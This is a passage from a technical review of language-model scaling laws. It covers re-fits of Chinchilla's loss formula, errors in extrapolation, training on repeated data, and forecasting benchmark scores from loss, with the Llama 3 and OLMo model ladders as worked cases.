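*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* reproduced Kaplan's result by training models on two datasets. It traced the difference from Chinchilla to the compute used by the last layer, the length of the warmup and the tuning of the optimizer. After correcting these, it obtained excellent agreement with Chinchilla. The last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into token probabilities, also takes a large share of the compute only in small models, so this explanation overlaps with the previous one. During warmup, at the start of training, developers gradually raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Kaplan's warmup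 always lasted 3,000 steps, a much larger share of a short run than of a long one.

Chinchilla's recommendation has held up, but the published constants in its loss formula have not. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a figure in the paper and re-fitted the two-variable formula. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, a summary of their work, lists three problems with the original fit. The formula matched the data poorly. Its confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had about 400. The formula also implied a ratio of tokens to parameters that disagreed with the paper's other two methods and with the 20 tokens per parameter used to train Chinchilla.

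The likely cause, according to DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), a Chinese summary of Weng's review, is that the fitting program minimised the average error over all runs instead of the sum. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. Rounding to two significant digits added more error. For a model of Chinchilla's size, rounding α to two decimal places can change A/N^α by up to 13%.

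The re-fit has a higher β and a higher floor. The original exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, imply that the best model size grows as C^0.45, and a higher β brings this closer to C^0.5. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) applied the IsoFLOP method to 235 of the reconstructed data points and found that the best model size grows as C^0.51 and the best number of tokens as C^0.49.

### Errors that grow with extrapolation

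The floor is hard to estimate because researchers fit the curve to small models, whose losses are well above the floor. *Neural Scaling Universality* estimates a floor of 1.76 for the Chinchilla data, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 1.69. Its curve fits the seven best losses with an R² of 0.9995, but a good fit over a limited range does not show that the floor is right.

The invented curve from the previous section, with a floor of 1.8 and an exponent of 0.1, can show why. Compare it with

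L = 1.7 + 0.7 × (C ÷ 10²²)^(−0.09)

Between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP, the two curves differ by less than 0.01 in loss, a gap that ordinary noise could easily hide. At 10²⁶ FLOP they still differ by only about 0.03. But the first curve reaches a loss of 1.95 at about 10²⁸ FLOP and the second at about 9 × 10²⁶, an elevenfold difference. Forecasts of the compute needed for a given loss are therefore much less certain than forecasts of the loss at a given compute, particularly near the loss floor.

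The constants from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* have the same weakness. For a model of Chinchilla's size trained on as much data, they predict a loss of 1.61, of which 1.35 is the floor. The 95% confidence interval for the floor runs from 1.0 to 1.6, which is more than twice as wide as the predicted reducible loss of 0.26. Errors in the floor and the other constants partly cancel within the range of the experiments, because the constants together have to match the measured losses, but the errors may not cancel for a model more than a hundred times as large.

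Leaving out the floor also changes the exponent. The forum post *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* rewrites Chinchilla's law as a function of compute with a floor of 1.69 and an exponent of about 0.15, three times Kaplan's 0.050. The two laws are closer than their exponents make them look, because Kaplan's exponent applies to the whole loss and Chinchilla's applies only to the part above the floor. At a loss of 2.5, that part is 0.81, so the whole loss in Chinchilla's law falls with a local exponent of 0.15 × 0.81 ÷ 2.5, or about 0.05. The curves separate as loss approaches the floor. The post points out that Kaplan and colleagues predicted that a pure power law could not continue indefinitely.

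The learning-rate schedule affects which losses belong in the fit. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the loss. A loss recorded halfway through a long run is therefore higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that this had misled Kaplan and colleagues, but *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* found that careful decay was not essential for Chinchilla's law to hold. The schedule still matters for predicting the loss itself, because a curve fitted to runs without decay will predict too high a loss for a run with decay.

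Losses recorded during training can still be useful. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* collected results from 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. It recommends fitting the intermediate losses of each run as well as the final one. This adds many more points for little extra compute, though points from one run share its random variation and so provide less information than the same number of points from separate runs.

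Weng ends the review with a toy simulation of these problems. Readers can change the precision of the losses, the amount of noise and the range of the fitted data, and see how the curve and the recommended model size respond. According to DeepTech深科技, small changes in these settings can produce entirely different predictions. Because the simulation uses artificial data, it shows how sensitive the procedure is but doesn't measure the errors in real forecasts.

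Outsiders often cannot check which choices went into a published curve. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 scaling-law papers and found that most left out details needed to reproduce the fit. It argues that the formula, the training setup and the fitting method can each change a study's conclusions. For example, readers relied on Chinchilla's constants for two years before the replication exposed the errors.

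### When the training text runs out

The two-variable formula assumes that every training token is new. If developers have more compute than they can use on new text, they can train on the same text several times, but each additional pass improves the model less. Muennighoff and colleagues modelled this in 2023 by letting the value of repeated tokens decay exponentially.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* extends the idea by making the decay depend on the size of the model and the amount of data. It replaces D in the formula with the effective number of tokens:

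D_eff = D × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*)))

Here r is the number of extra passes through the text, and R* is the most they can contribute, as a multiple of the fresh data. With the published constants, a 600-million-parameter model with 12 billion fresh tokens has an R* of about 4. Four passes in total (r = 3) are then equivalent to one pass through 37 billion fresh tokens, although the model processes 48 billion. The predicted loss is 2.44, compared with 2.40 for 48 billion fresh tokens and 2.71 for a single pass through the 12 billion. Endless repetition would lower the predicted loss only to 2.36, while unlimited fresh text would lower it to 2.02.

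Repeating data helps less at larger scales. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion fresh tokens, the same constants give an R* of about 1.5, although this is an extrapolation to a model more than ten times the size of the largest in the study. Paraphrasing the text with another model works better than repeating it only for small models or very small amounts of data per parameter.

In this formula, extra passes never raise the loss, but other researchers have found that they can, because a model begins to memorise its training text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a formula in which any finite dataset has a critical model size. Models larger than this do worse even with unlimited compute, and the lowest loss they can reach stays above the floor for unlimited data. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, also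 include a penalty for memorisation:

P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

Here, U is the number of unique tokens and R is the total number of passes, so the penalty is zero for a single pass. For repeated passes, the penalty grows with model size and shrinks as the number of unique tokens increases.

The severity of the penalty depends partly on the training recipe. Vegesna and colleagues found that larger models trained on repeated text need much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorisation. When they used suitable weight decay and combined the predictions of several models in an ensemble, loss kept falling as compute grew on a fixed dataset, while earlier recipes got worse. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* also tuned weight decay, which may be why its formula needs no such penalty.

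As a result, the recommendations for very large budgets differ widely. For 5 trillion unique tokens, Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter gives a model of 250 billion parameters. Vegesna and colleagues extrapolate their law to 10²⁹ FLOP and get about 7,000 times as many parameters, summed over the ensemble. They tested their rule for setting weight decay and similar quantities at 16 times the compute used to fit it. This gives some support for modest extrapolation, but very little for a claim about quadrillions of parameters.

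### Constants for one recipe

A fitted curve can predict the loss of a larger model only if the developer keeps the recipe and the test text the same. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the loss curves for different kinds of text were roughly parallel, so changing the test text should mainly change the loss floor, E, rather than the exponents. The floors of 1.35 on Dolma-3 and 1.69 in the Chinchilla paper do not show which recipe is better, because the text and the tokenizer both differ.

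The exponents can differ between recipes too. When compute grows a hundredfold, the original Chinchilla exponents imply a model about 8 times as large, while those from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* imply one about 16 times as large. Some of that gap may come from noise and from the smaller models in the newer study, and the re-fit of Chinchilla narrows it. Even so, a curve that combines E from one study with exponents from another would describe neither recipe.

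A developer who changes the architecture, data or optimizer has to train a new set of small models and refit the constants that relate loss to compute.

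## Predicting scores from loss within one recipe

A developer who has trained small models to find f can use the same models to find g. The developer tests each model on the benchmark, plots its score against its loss and fits an S-shaped curve to the points. The curve usually has the same form as in the earlier invented example, but the developer estimates its constants from the data.

One curve can predict scores for models of different sizes only if those models get the same score at the same loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and ran 12 tests on checkpoints saved throughout training. On each test, the three sizes fell on one curve when plotted against pretraining loss. Another 28 models,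 with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion training tokens, gave much the same result. A large model early in its training therefore scores about as well as a smaller one that has trained for longer, if their losses are equal.

Du and colleagues used the general loss, averaged over all kinds of text. Many forecasters instead use the task loss, which is measured only on the benchmark's correct answers. The two best-documented forecasts, for Llama 3 and OLMo 2, were both based on it.

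### The Llama 3 forecast

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast the score of its 405-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Meta first trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, and used the IsoFLOP method to find the best model size at each budget. It then fitted a straight line to the task loss of these best models, normalised for answer length, against the logarithm of compute. Extending the line to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gave a prediction of the large model's task loss.

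In the second step, Meta fitted an S-curve to predict accuracy from task loss. The small models covered only the lower part of the curve, so Meta added its older Llama 2 models to the fit. The forecast slightly underestimated the large model's accuracy, although the largest of the new small models had used only about 1/3,800 as much compute.

Only the first step had to extrapolate that far. The second step started much closer to its target because the largest Llama 2 model had about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. Llama 2 also had different training data and a different tokenizer, so the forecast already assumed that the same g held for both recipes. That assumption worked here, but ARC Challenge was a weak test of it because the benchmark was nearly solved. The post-trained version of the 405-billion-parameter model scores 96.9% on it.

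### The OLMo model ladder

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, made similar forecasts for more benchmarks and kept the recipe fixed. Their targets were two open OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The ladder had four model sizes (190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters), each trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. These 16 runs took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, less than 1% of the compute for the two targets together.

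Because both targets were overtrained, Bhagia and colleagues predicted task loss with the two-variable Chinchilla formula. For MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, the fit was

L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

in bits per byte. They then fitted the S-curve to about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy, most of them from versions saved during training:

S = 1 − 0.74 ÷ (1 + exp(−4.83 × (L − 0.62)))

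For the 7-billion-parameter model, the first formula gives 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.75 bits per byte, and the second converts this to a score of about 52%. The published constants are rounded, which matters when N is in the billions. The actual forecast was closer, missing the model's score of roughly 49% by 0.6 points.

The table shows the absolute errors, in percentage points, for all eight benchmarks. It also shows the errors from a second version of the forecast, which used general loss on C4, a sample of web text, as the middle step.

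| Benchmark | Questions | Task loss, 7B | Task loss, 13B | General loss, 7B | General loss, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
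| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 5.1 |

With task loss, the errors average 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger one. Chance explains some of this error, since OpenBookQA has only 500 questions and therefore a standard error of about 2 points, so even a perfect forecast could miss the measured score by that much. But the errors of 10 and 11 points on ARC-Challenge are much too large to be explained by chance.

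On that benchmark, the errors of the two steps added up. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the predicted task loss was 7.0% too high, and the S-curve had a relative error of 7.6% even when given the true loss. Both errors made the forecast too pessimistic, and the whole chain was off by 16.9%. Errors can also cancel. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the first step was off by 11.4% and the second by 4.3%, but the whole chain was off by only 1.8%. A single accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that both steps are accurate.

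Bhagia and colleagues left two noisy benchmarks, BoolQ and WinoGrande, out of their main set of eight, so the headline errors are probably somewhat lower than those on an arbitrary benchmark. They also found a way to identify unreliable benchmarks in advance. The more the largest ladder model's task loss varied over its last ten checkpoints, the larger the error in the target model's predicted accuracy tended to be, with a correlation of about 0.8 across ten benchmarks.

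A ladder that used only 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute was much less accurate, and the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. The full ladder also gave larger errors for a 32-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion-parameter one, although the same benchmarks remained the easiest to predict.

### General loss or task loss

General loss predicted scores surprisingly well in the OLMo comparison, with average errors of about 2.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.5 for the other, both smaller than with task loss. Most of this advantage comes from the two ARC benchmarks. Bhagia and colleagues recommend task loss because it was more accurate on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have the most questions and so the least noise. They also warn that loss on web text may predict scores poorly on benchmarks from other domains.

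Most published compute-to-loss curves use general loss, so a g fitted to it can turn any new point on such a curve into a score. Task loss requires a new first step for every benchmark. Accurate forecasts through task loss show that loss on the right answers, predicted from small models trained on the same data, is often a good enough guide to how many answers a model gets right. They don't show that general loss determines the score, because a change in training data can shift task loss without changing general loss.

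### Fitting scores to compute directly

If each step adds its own error, it may be better to leave out the middle. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted scores directly to compute in 130 training runs at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For models with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, they propose

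−ln S = A ÷ C^α

On multiple-choice tests, they first rescale S so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a model scores 20% at 10²¹ FLOP and 40% at 10²². The negative logarithms of these scores are 1.61 and 0.92, so ten times the compute multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.57. The law then predicts 59% at 10²³ FLOP and 74% at 10²⁴. The law produces an S-shaped curve with only two constants, A and α.

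Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over all benchmarks was 1.5 points, against 4.7 for a two-step forecast with an S-curve as g and 4.4 for one with a straight line. They attribute the difference to compounding errors, and say that the two-step fits often matched the training data better but still extrapolated worse. In their averages, however, the direct law also fitted the training data slightly better (an R² of 0.986, against 0.974 for the S-curve version), so the two-step forecasts may have been less accurate simply because their fits were worse.

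Bhagia and colleagues had also tried a one-step formula, with much worse results. Its average error was above 30 points, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted function did not vary with model size. However, that formula had seven constants fitted to only the 16 finished ladder models, so the number of constants may matter more than the number of steps.

The direct law has had an easier test than the chains. The OLMo targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder run, and Meta extrapolated much further still. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded from the fit every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the law can't forecast a benchmark until some small models reach that threshold. The law also depends on the training data. Models trained on C4 alone stayed at chance level in mathematics and programming.

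They extended the law in two ways. The first replaces A ÷ C^α with separate terms for parameters and tokens, which makes it usable for overtrained models. Its average error on runs left out of the fit was 1.8 points. The second predicts how often at least one of several attempts at a programming problem succeeds, with an error of 2.8 points. Neither version includes loss, so if a developer changes the recipe and the score changes, a direct fit can't show whether the cause was better text prediction or a different relation between loss and score.

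### Learning the curve from past runs

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network, NeuNeu, instead of a fixed formula to predict how a language model's accuracy will change during training. They trained it on 144 public runs covering six model sizes and 24 datasets, with results on 66 tasks. NeuNeu takes the accuracies from the first part of a run and the probability the language model gave to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It predicts the accuracy at a later point, with a range.

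Given the first 20% of each new run, NeuNeu predicted accuracy over the other 80% with an average error of 1.99 points. S-curves fitted separately to each task had an error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave them the true later losses rather than forecasts. NeuNeu also chose the better of two training configurations 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the S-curves. Its prediction ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

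About 90% of the improvement came from using a flexible network and giving it the run's earlier accuracies. The other 10% came from the individual token probabilities. Adding the average loss to the accuracies did not improve the predictions. This fits the earlier argument that averaging over all tokens hides changes in the few that affect a benchmark score.

The comparison also favours NeuNeu because it saw accuracies from the run being predicted, while the S-curves did not. NeuNeu needs a fifth of that run to be complete, by which time a developer has used far more compute than the 1% that a ladder needs, so it is better suited to deciding whether to continue a run than whether to start one.

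The S-curves failed most clearly on models from other recipes. Their errors on Pythia, an older family of open models, and on OLMo-Hybrid, which isn't a pure Transformer, were about four times as large as on new runs of the original recipe. This happened even when the S-curves were given the models' true losses, so the failure lies in g.

### How multiple-choice scoring weakens the link

Even within one recipe, most benchmarks add noise to the relation between task loss and accuracy. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the source of this noise using five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The scoring program takes the probability that the model gives to the text of the right answer, divides it by the total probability of all the listed options, and awards a point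 if the right answer has the largest share.

In the following invented example, three models of increasing size answer one four-choice question. Most of the probability goes to text outside the four options.

| Model | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Other two options | Loss on right answer | Share of right answer | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 3.91 | 44% | 1 |
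| Medium | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3.22 | 33% | 0 |
| Large | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 50% | 1 |

The loss on the right answer falls steadily, but the medium model gets the question wrong because the probability it assigns to one wrong answer has also risen.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect by correlating each question's score with training compute across a family of models. On ARC Challenge, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced the number further. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern. The Brier score gives partial credit because it measures the squared error of the probabilities, but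 it did not restore the correlation, since it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

They argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another may turn a correct answer into an incorrect one or make no difference. Yet Bhagia and colleagues predicted MMLU accuracy to within a point from the loss on right answers alone. The two results are compatible if the wrong options affect accuracy similarly in all models trained with one recipe, so that the fitted S-curve already includes their average effect. A new recipe could change that effect without changing the loss on right answers.

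Bhagia and colleagues also tried forecasting with a loss that compares the right answer with the wrong options. When they knew the true value of this loss, it predicted accuracy better, with an average relative error of 2.75% instead of 3.6%. But the loss was harder to use in a forecast because it varied so little. On PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, a value of 0.69 corresponded to guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%. Tiny errors in predicting the loss therefore became large errors in the predicted score, and the full forecast was off by more than 5 points on average.

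### Tasks that follow no simple curve

All the forecasts so far assume that the score rises smoothly as loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this on 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 tasks (39%) had scores that lie on a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise.

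This count includes tasks with a sudden rise, so it is not quite a failure rate for the S-curve method. Those tasks fit an S-curve better than a straight line, and a forecaster may be able to predict them once some models are past the flat part. No rising curve will fit a task on which better models do worse. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of work with small models, concludes that choosing the metric carefully makes some tasks more regular, but not all. Gadre and colleagues forecast the average over 17 tasks, which scales more smoothly than the individual tasks do.

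Small differences in procedure can also determine whether a task looks predictable. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of a second project that used some of the same training data and benchmarks. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in the second project, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ scores showed no trend in the second project, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

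The text used to measure loss also matters. When Lourie and colleagues plotted HellaSwag scores against loss on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection, followed the same curve. When they plotted the same scores against loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at any given loss. This is probably because a model trained only on web text predicts code badly, which moves its points towards higher losses. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which training data looked better. A developer who keeps to one recipe can avoid this problem by always using the same test text, but a comparison of two recipes may depend entirely on which text is used.

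### Sudden gains and loss thresholds

A score that stays flat and then rises is the worst case for a ladder, because all the small models may be on the flat part. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concluded that extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many such jumps come from researchers' choice of metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", whereas linear or continuous ones show smooth progress. For example, suppose the answer to a sum has five tokens and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. As that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance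 of a fully correct answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The loss per token falls from 0.69 to 0.36 to 0.11, so a forecaster tracking the loss would see the improvement long before the score moved much.

Du and colleagues found jumps that this argument doesn't fully explain. Scores improved from the start on eight of their 12 tests. On the other four, all three model sizes scored no better than guessing until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The smaller models in the study, trained on at most 500 billion tokens, never rose clearly above chance on these four tests. The 2.2 threshold applies only to that text and tokenizer, and fine-tuning may move such a threshold.

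To test the metric explanation, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. Both improved markedly below the same threshold. The Brier score also improved somewhat above it, but they point out that this need not mean the model was learning to answer. For example, a model might pick one of four options at random and give it a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. Its Brier score would average 1.02, where lower is better. If it gave every option 0.25 instead, the score would improve to 0.75 without any gain in knowledge.

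Neither measure settles the question, because a continuous measure can still depend on the wrong options. The test format may matter too. Bhagia and colleagues forecast MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts, and in that format even models with 190 million parameters gave useful data. When the prompt listed the options and the model had to reply with a letter, small models did no better than guessing. Their two large models started to improve quickly on all benchmarks at once, after about 70,000 training steps for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 for the larger one. By the 6ND rule, each had used roughly 1.2 to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP by then. The simultaneous improvement suggests that the models were learning to answer with letters rather than learning each subject.

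Format probably doesn't fully explain the thresholds in Du et al., though. Scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt, improved from the start in their experiments, and GSM8K, one of the four tests that improved late, has no answer options. They suspect that those four tests are harder.

With the letter format, equal loss also no longer meant equal scores. Bhagia's two large models had different curves, so each needed its own g, fitted to versions saved after the jump. The resulting MMLU forecasts were within half a point of the actual scores, but they required the first 50% of the smaller model's training run and the first 25% of the larger one's.

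Other experiments suggest that some jumps are real changes in the model. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary. It also notes that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had accepted that some real discontinuities could exist. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting point. On an addition task, it replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, and the models still fell into two separate groups. For such a task, a curve fitted to average scores may predict a score that hardly any single model gets. A forecaster would do better to estimate the probability that a run ends up in the successful group.

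## Experiments that change the pretraining recipe

A new pretraining recipe may change f, by reaching a given loss with less compute, or g, by producing a model that scores higher at the same loss. To find out which changed, researchers train models with different recipes, measure their loss on the same text and compare the benchmark scores of models with equal loss. If all the models fall on one curve of score against loss, the recipes share the same g, and the better recipe is the one that reaches each loss with less compute.

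Many of these experiments measure task loss instead of accuracy, because models small enough to retrain many times often score no better than chance. Measuring task loss tests only the first half of g, from general loss to task loss, and would miss a change in the probabilities of the wrong answers.

### Predicting one loss from another

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six datasets. Some of the datasets were entirely code and others contained none. They first paired models that had the same number of parameters and training tokens but different data, and measured each model's loss on its own kind of text. One loss predicted the other through a formula they call a shifted power law:

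L₁ = E₁ + K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ

E₀ and E₁ are the loss floors of the two datasets, so the formula is a power law between the two reducible losses. The floors come from separate fits, which leaves only K and κ to estimate.

The shifted power law follows if loss on each dataset is a power law in compute, with L₀ = E₀ + A₀ × C^(−α₀) and L₁ = E₁ + A₁ × C^(−α₁). Solving the first equation for C and substituting into the second gives κ = α₁/α₀ and K = A₁/A₀^κ. If κ is 1, both reducible losses shrink by the same percentage as compute grows. Across all pairs of datasets, κ lay between 0.88 and 1.13, so halving the reducible loss on one dataset corresponded to a cut of 46% to 54% on another. K varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72.

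The fitted curves also predicted the losses of six models with 3.3 billion parameters, each trained with about 20 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. A developer who already has a full set of runs on one dataset can estimate the compute-to-loss curve for a new dataset from as few as eight additional runs, more accurately than by fitting those eight runs alone.

These pairs show how f changes with the data, but they can't show whether g changes because they compare different models on different texts. To test g, Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared each model's loss on its training data with the same model's loss on other text or on a benchmark's correct answers. A shifted power law fitted here too, but E₁ is now the lowest loss that a model trained on the first dataset could reach on the second. E₁ was often well above the loss that training directly on the second dataset would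 achieve. For models trained on web text with little code and tested on code, κ was above 1, which means that each further improvement on web text lowered the loss on code by less.

On benchmarks, κ was often below 1, and the returns increased instead. In a hypothetical case with κ = 0.5 and K = 1, cutting the reducible general loss from 1.0 to 0.9 lowers the task loss by 0.05, but cutting the general loss from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the task loss by 0.13. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that text resembling the benchmark is rare in the training data, and that models learn it only when they are large or late in training.

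### Changing one factor at a time

All of these models shared one architecture and one set of training methods. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) varied these too in *LLMs on the Line*. They trained a base model, saved checkpoints throughout the run and plotted task loss against loss on general text. Then they changed one factor, retrained from scratch and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the base model's line. They trained a Llama model with 417 million parameters and a Mamba model with 420 million. Llama is a Transformer, which compares each token with all earlier ones, while Mamba carries forward a running summary of the text. Including published models, the analysis covered more than 6,000 checkpoints and nine benchmarks.

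Changing the training data moved the line substantially. Even removing duplicate documents from The Pile dataset shifted it slightly. Switching between the Llama and Mamba architectures made little difference. Changes to depth, width, context length, learning rate, schedule and weight decay had almost no effect.

The table shows some of their individual models after about 8 billion training tokens. General loss is the average over five collections of text, and task loss is the average over five benchmarks. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for educational value.

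| Training data | Model | General loss | Task loss | MMLU only | PIQA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.94 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.96 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 3.73 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 3.76 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 4.14 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 4.18 |

Models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on C4 have nearly the same general loss, but their task losses differ by 0.7 to 0.9. Changing the architecture changes the task loss by at most 0.16. But most of the gap between the two datasets comes from MMLU, and the MMLU figure is unstable. A slightly smaller Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu had an MMLU loss of 3.26 instead of 2.14. On PIQA, which tests physical common sense, models trained on C4 do better. Changing the data can therefore raise g for one benchmark and lower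 it for another.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues set out to compare Adam with AdamW, a variant that handles weight decay differently, but most of the Adam runs failed to converge, so they left them out. Their finding about optimizers therefore covers only different settings of AdamW, and not newer optimizers such as Muon, which was starting to displace AdamW according to *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025).

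For tokenizers, they compared vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens and measured loss in bits per byte. The lines stayed close together, and the published version of the paper concludes that the tokenizer has a minor effect, although one sentence still lists it with data as an influence. In Schaeffer and Koyejo's experiment with 85 tokenizers, bits per byte barely predicted scores. The two results are compatible because that experiment compared finished models whose scores hardly differed, whereas these lines cover whole training runs.

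One group of published models lay clearly off the line even though the data and architecture matched. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect weight tying, in which a model uses the same table of numbers to read tokens and to predict them, but they did not test this. They also cite 2024 work by Saunshi and colleagues, which found that growing a model gradually, starting each deeper version from the layers of a shallower one, changed how perplexity translated into accuracy. Design and training procedure can therefore affect g, even if the usual choices mostly don't.

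### One curve for one data source

Later experiments support the single curve for fixed data. *Small-Scale Experiments*, from October 2026, calls it the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and tests it on where to place normalization layers, a question that took researchers years to settle. These layers keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. The original Transformer had them after each block (post-norm), but most later models have them before it (pre-norm). The test used models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters and at least 128 combinations of training settings for each design and size. On ARC-Easy and several other benchmarks, both designs followed the same trend of accuracy against loss. Pre-norm reached low losses with less compute at these sizes, so its advantage is in f, the relation between compute and loss.

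The paper accepts that changing the data breaks the correspondence, but paraphrasing the documents may not. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, some runs repeated the original documents, while others used paraphrases that a small language model had written as question-and-answer text, tables, lists of frequently asked questions or mathematics problems. Although the wording and format differed greatly, these runs fell on one curve, both for average accuracy on five tests and for the loss on correct answers in mathematics, trivia and programming. The content of the source documents may therefore matter more to g than their wording and format, at least for models with up to 600 million parameters.

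### Equal loss with unequal transfer

In *Scale Efficiently* (2021), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues pretrained and fine-tuned more than 200 Transformers with 5 million to 30 billion parameters, varying their depth, width and other dimensions. Pretraining loss depended on a model's size and hardly at all on its shape, as Kaplan and colleagues had found, but scores after fine-tuning depended strongly on shape. In one comparison, a wide model with 12 layers had a better perplexity than a narrower one with 32 layers, but scored 1.4 to 3.4 points lower on three sets of language tasks.

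Tay and colleagues claimed that among models of similar size, where differences in loss are small, shape can affect scores more than those differences do. They did not deny that larger models with lower loss generally score higher. But developers usually choose between designs of similar size, so relying on a relation that holds from tiny models to huge ones may still lead them to the wrong design.

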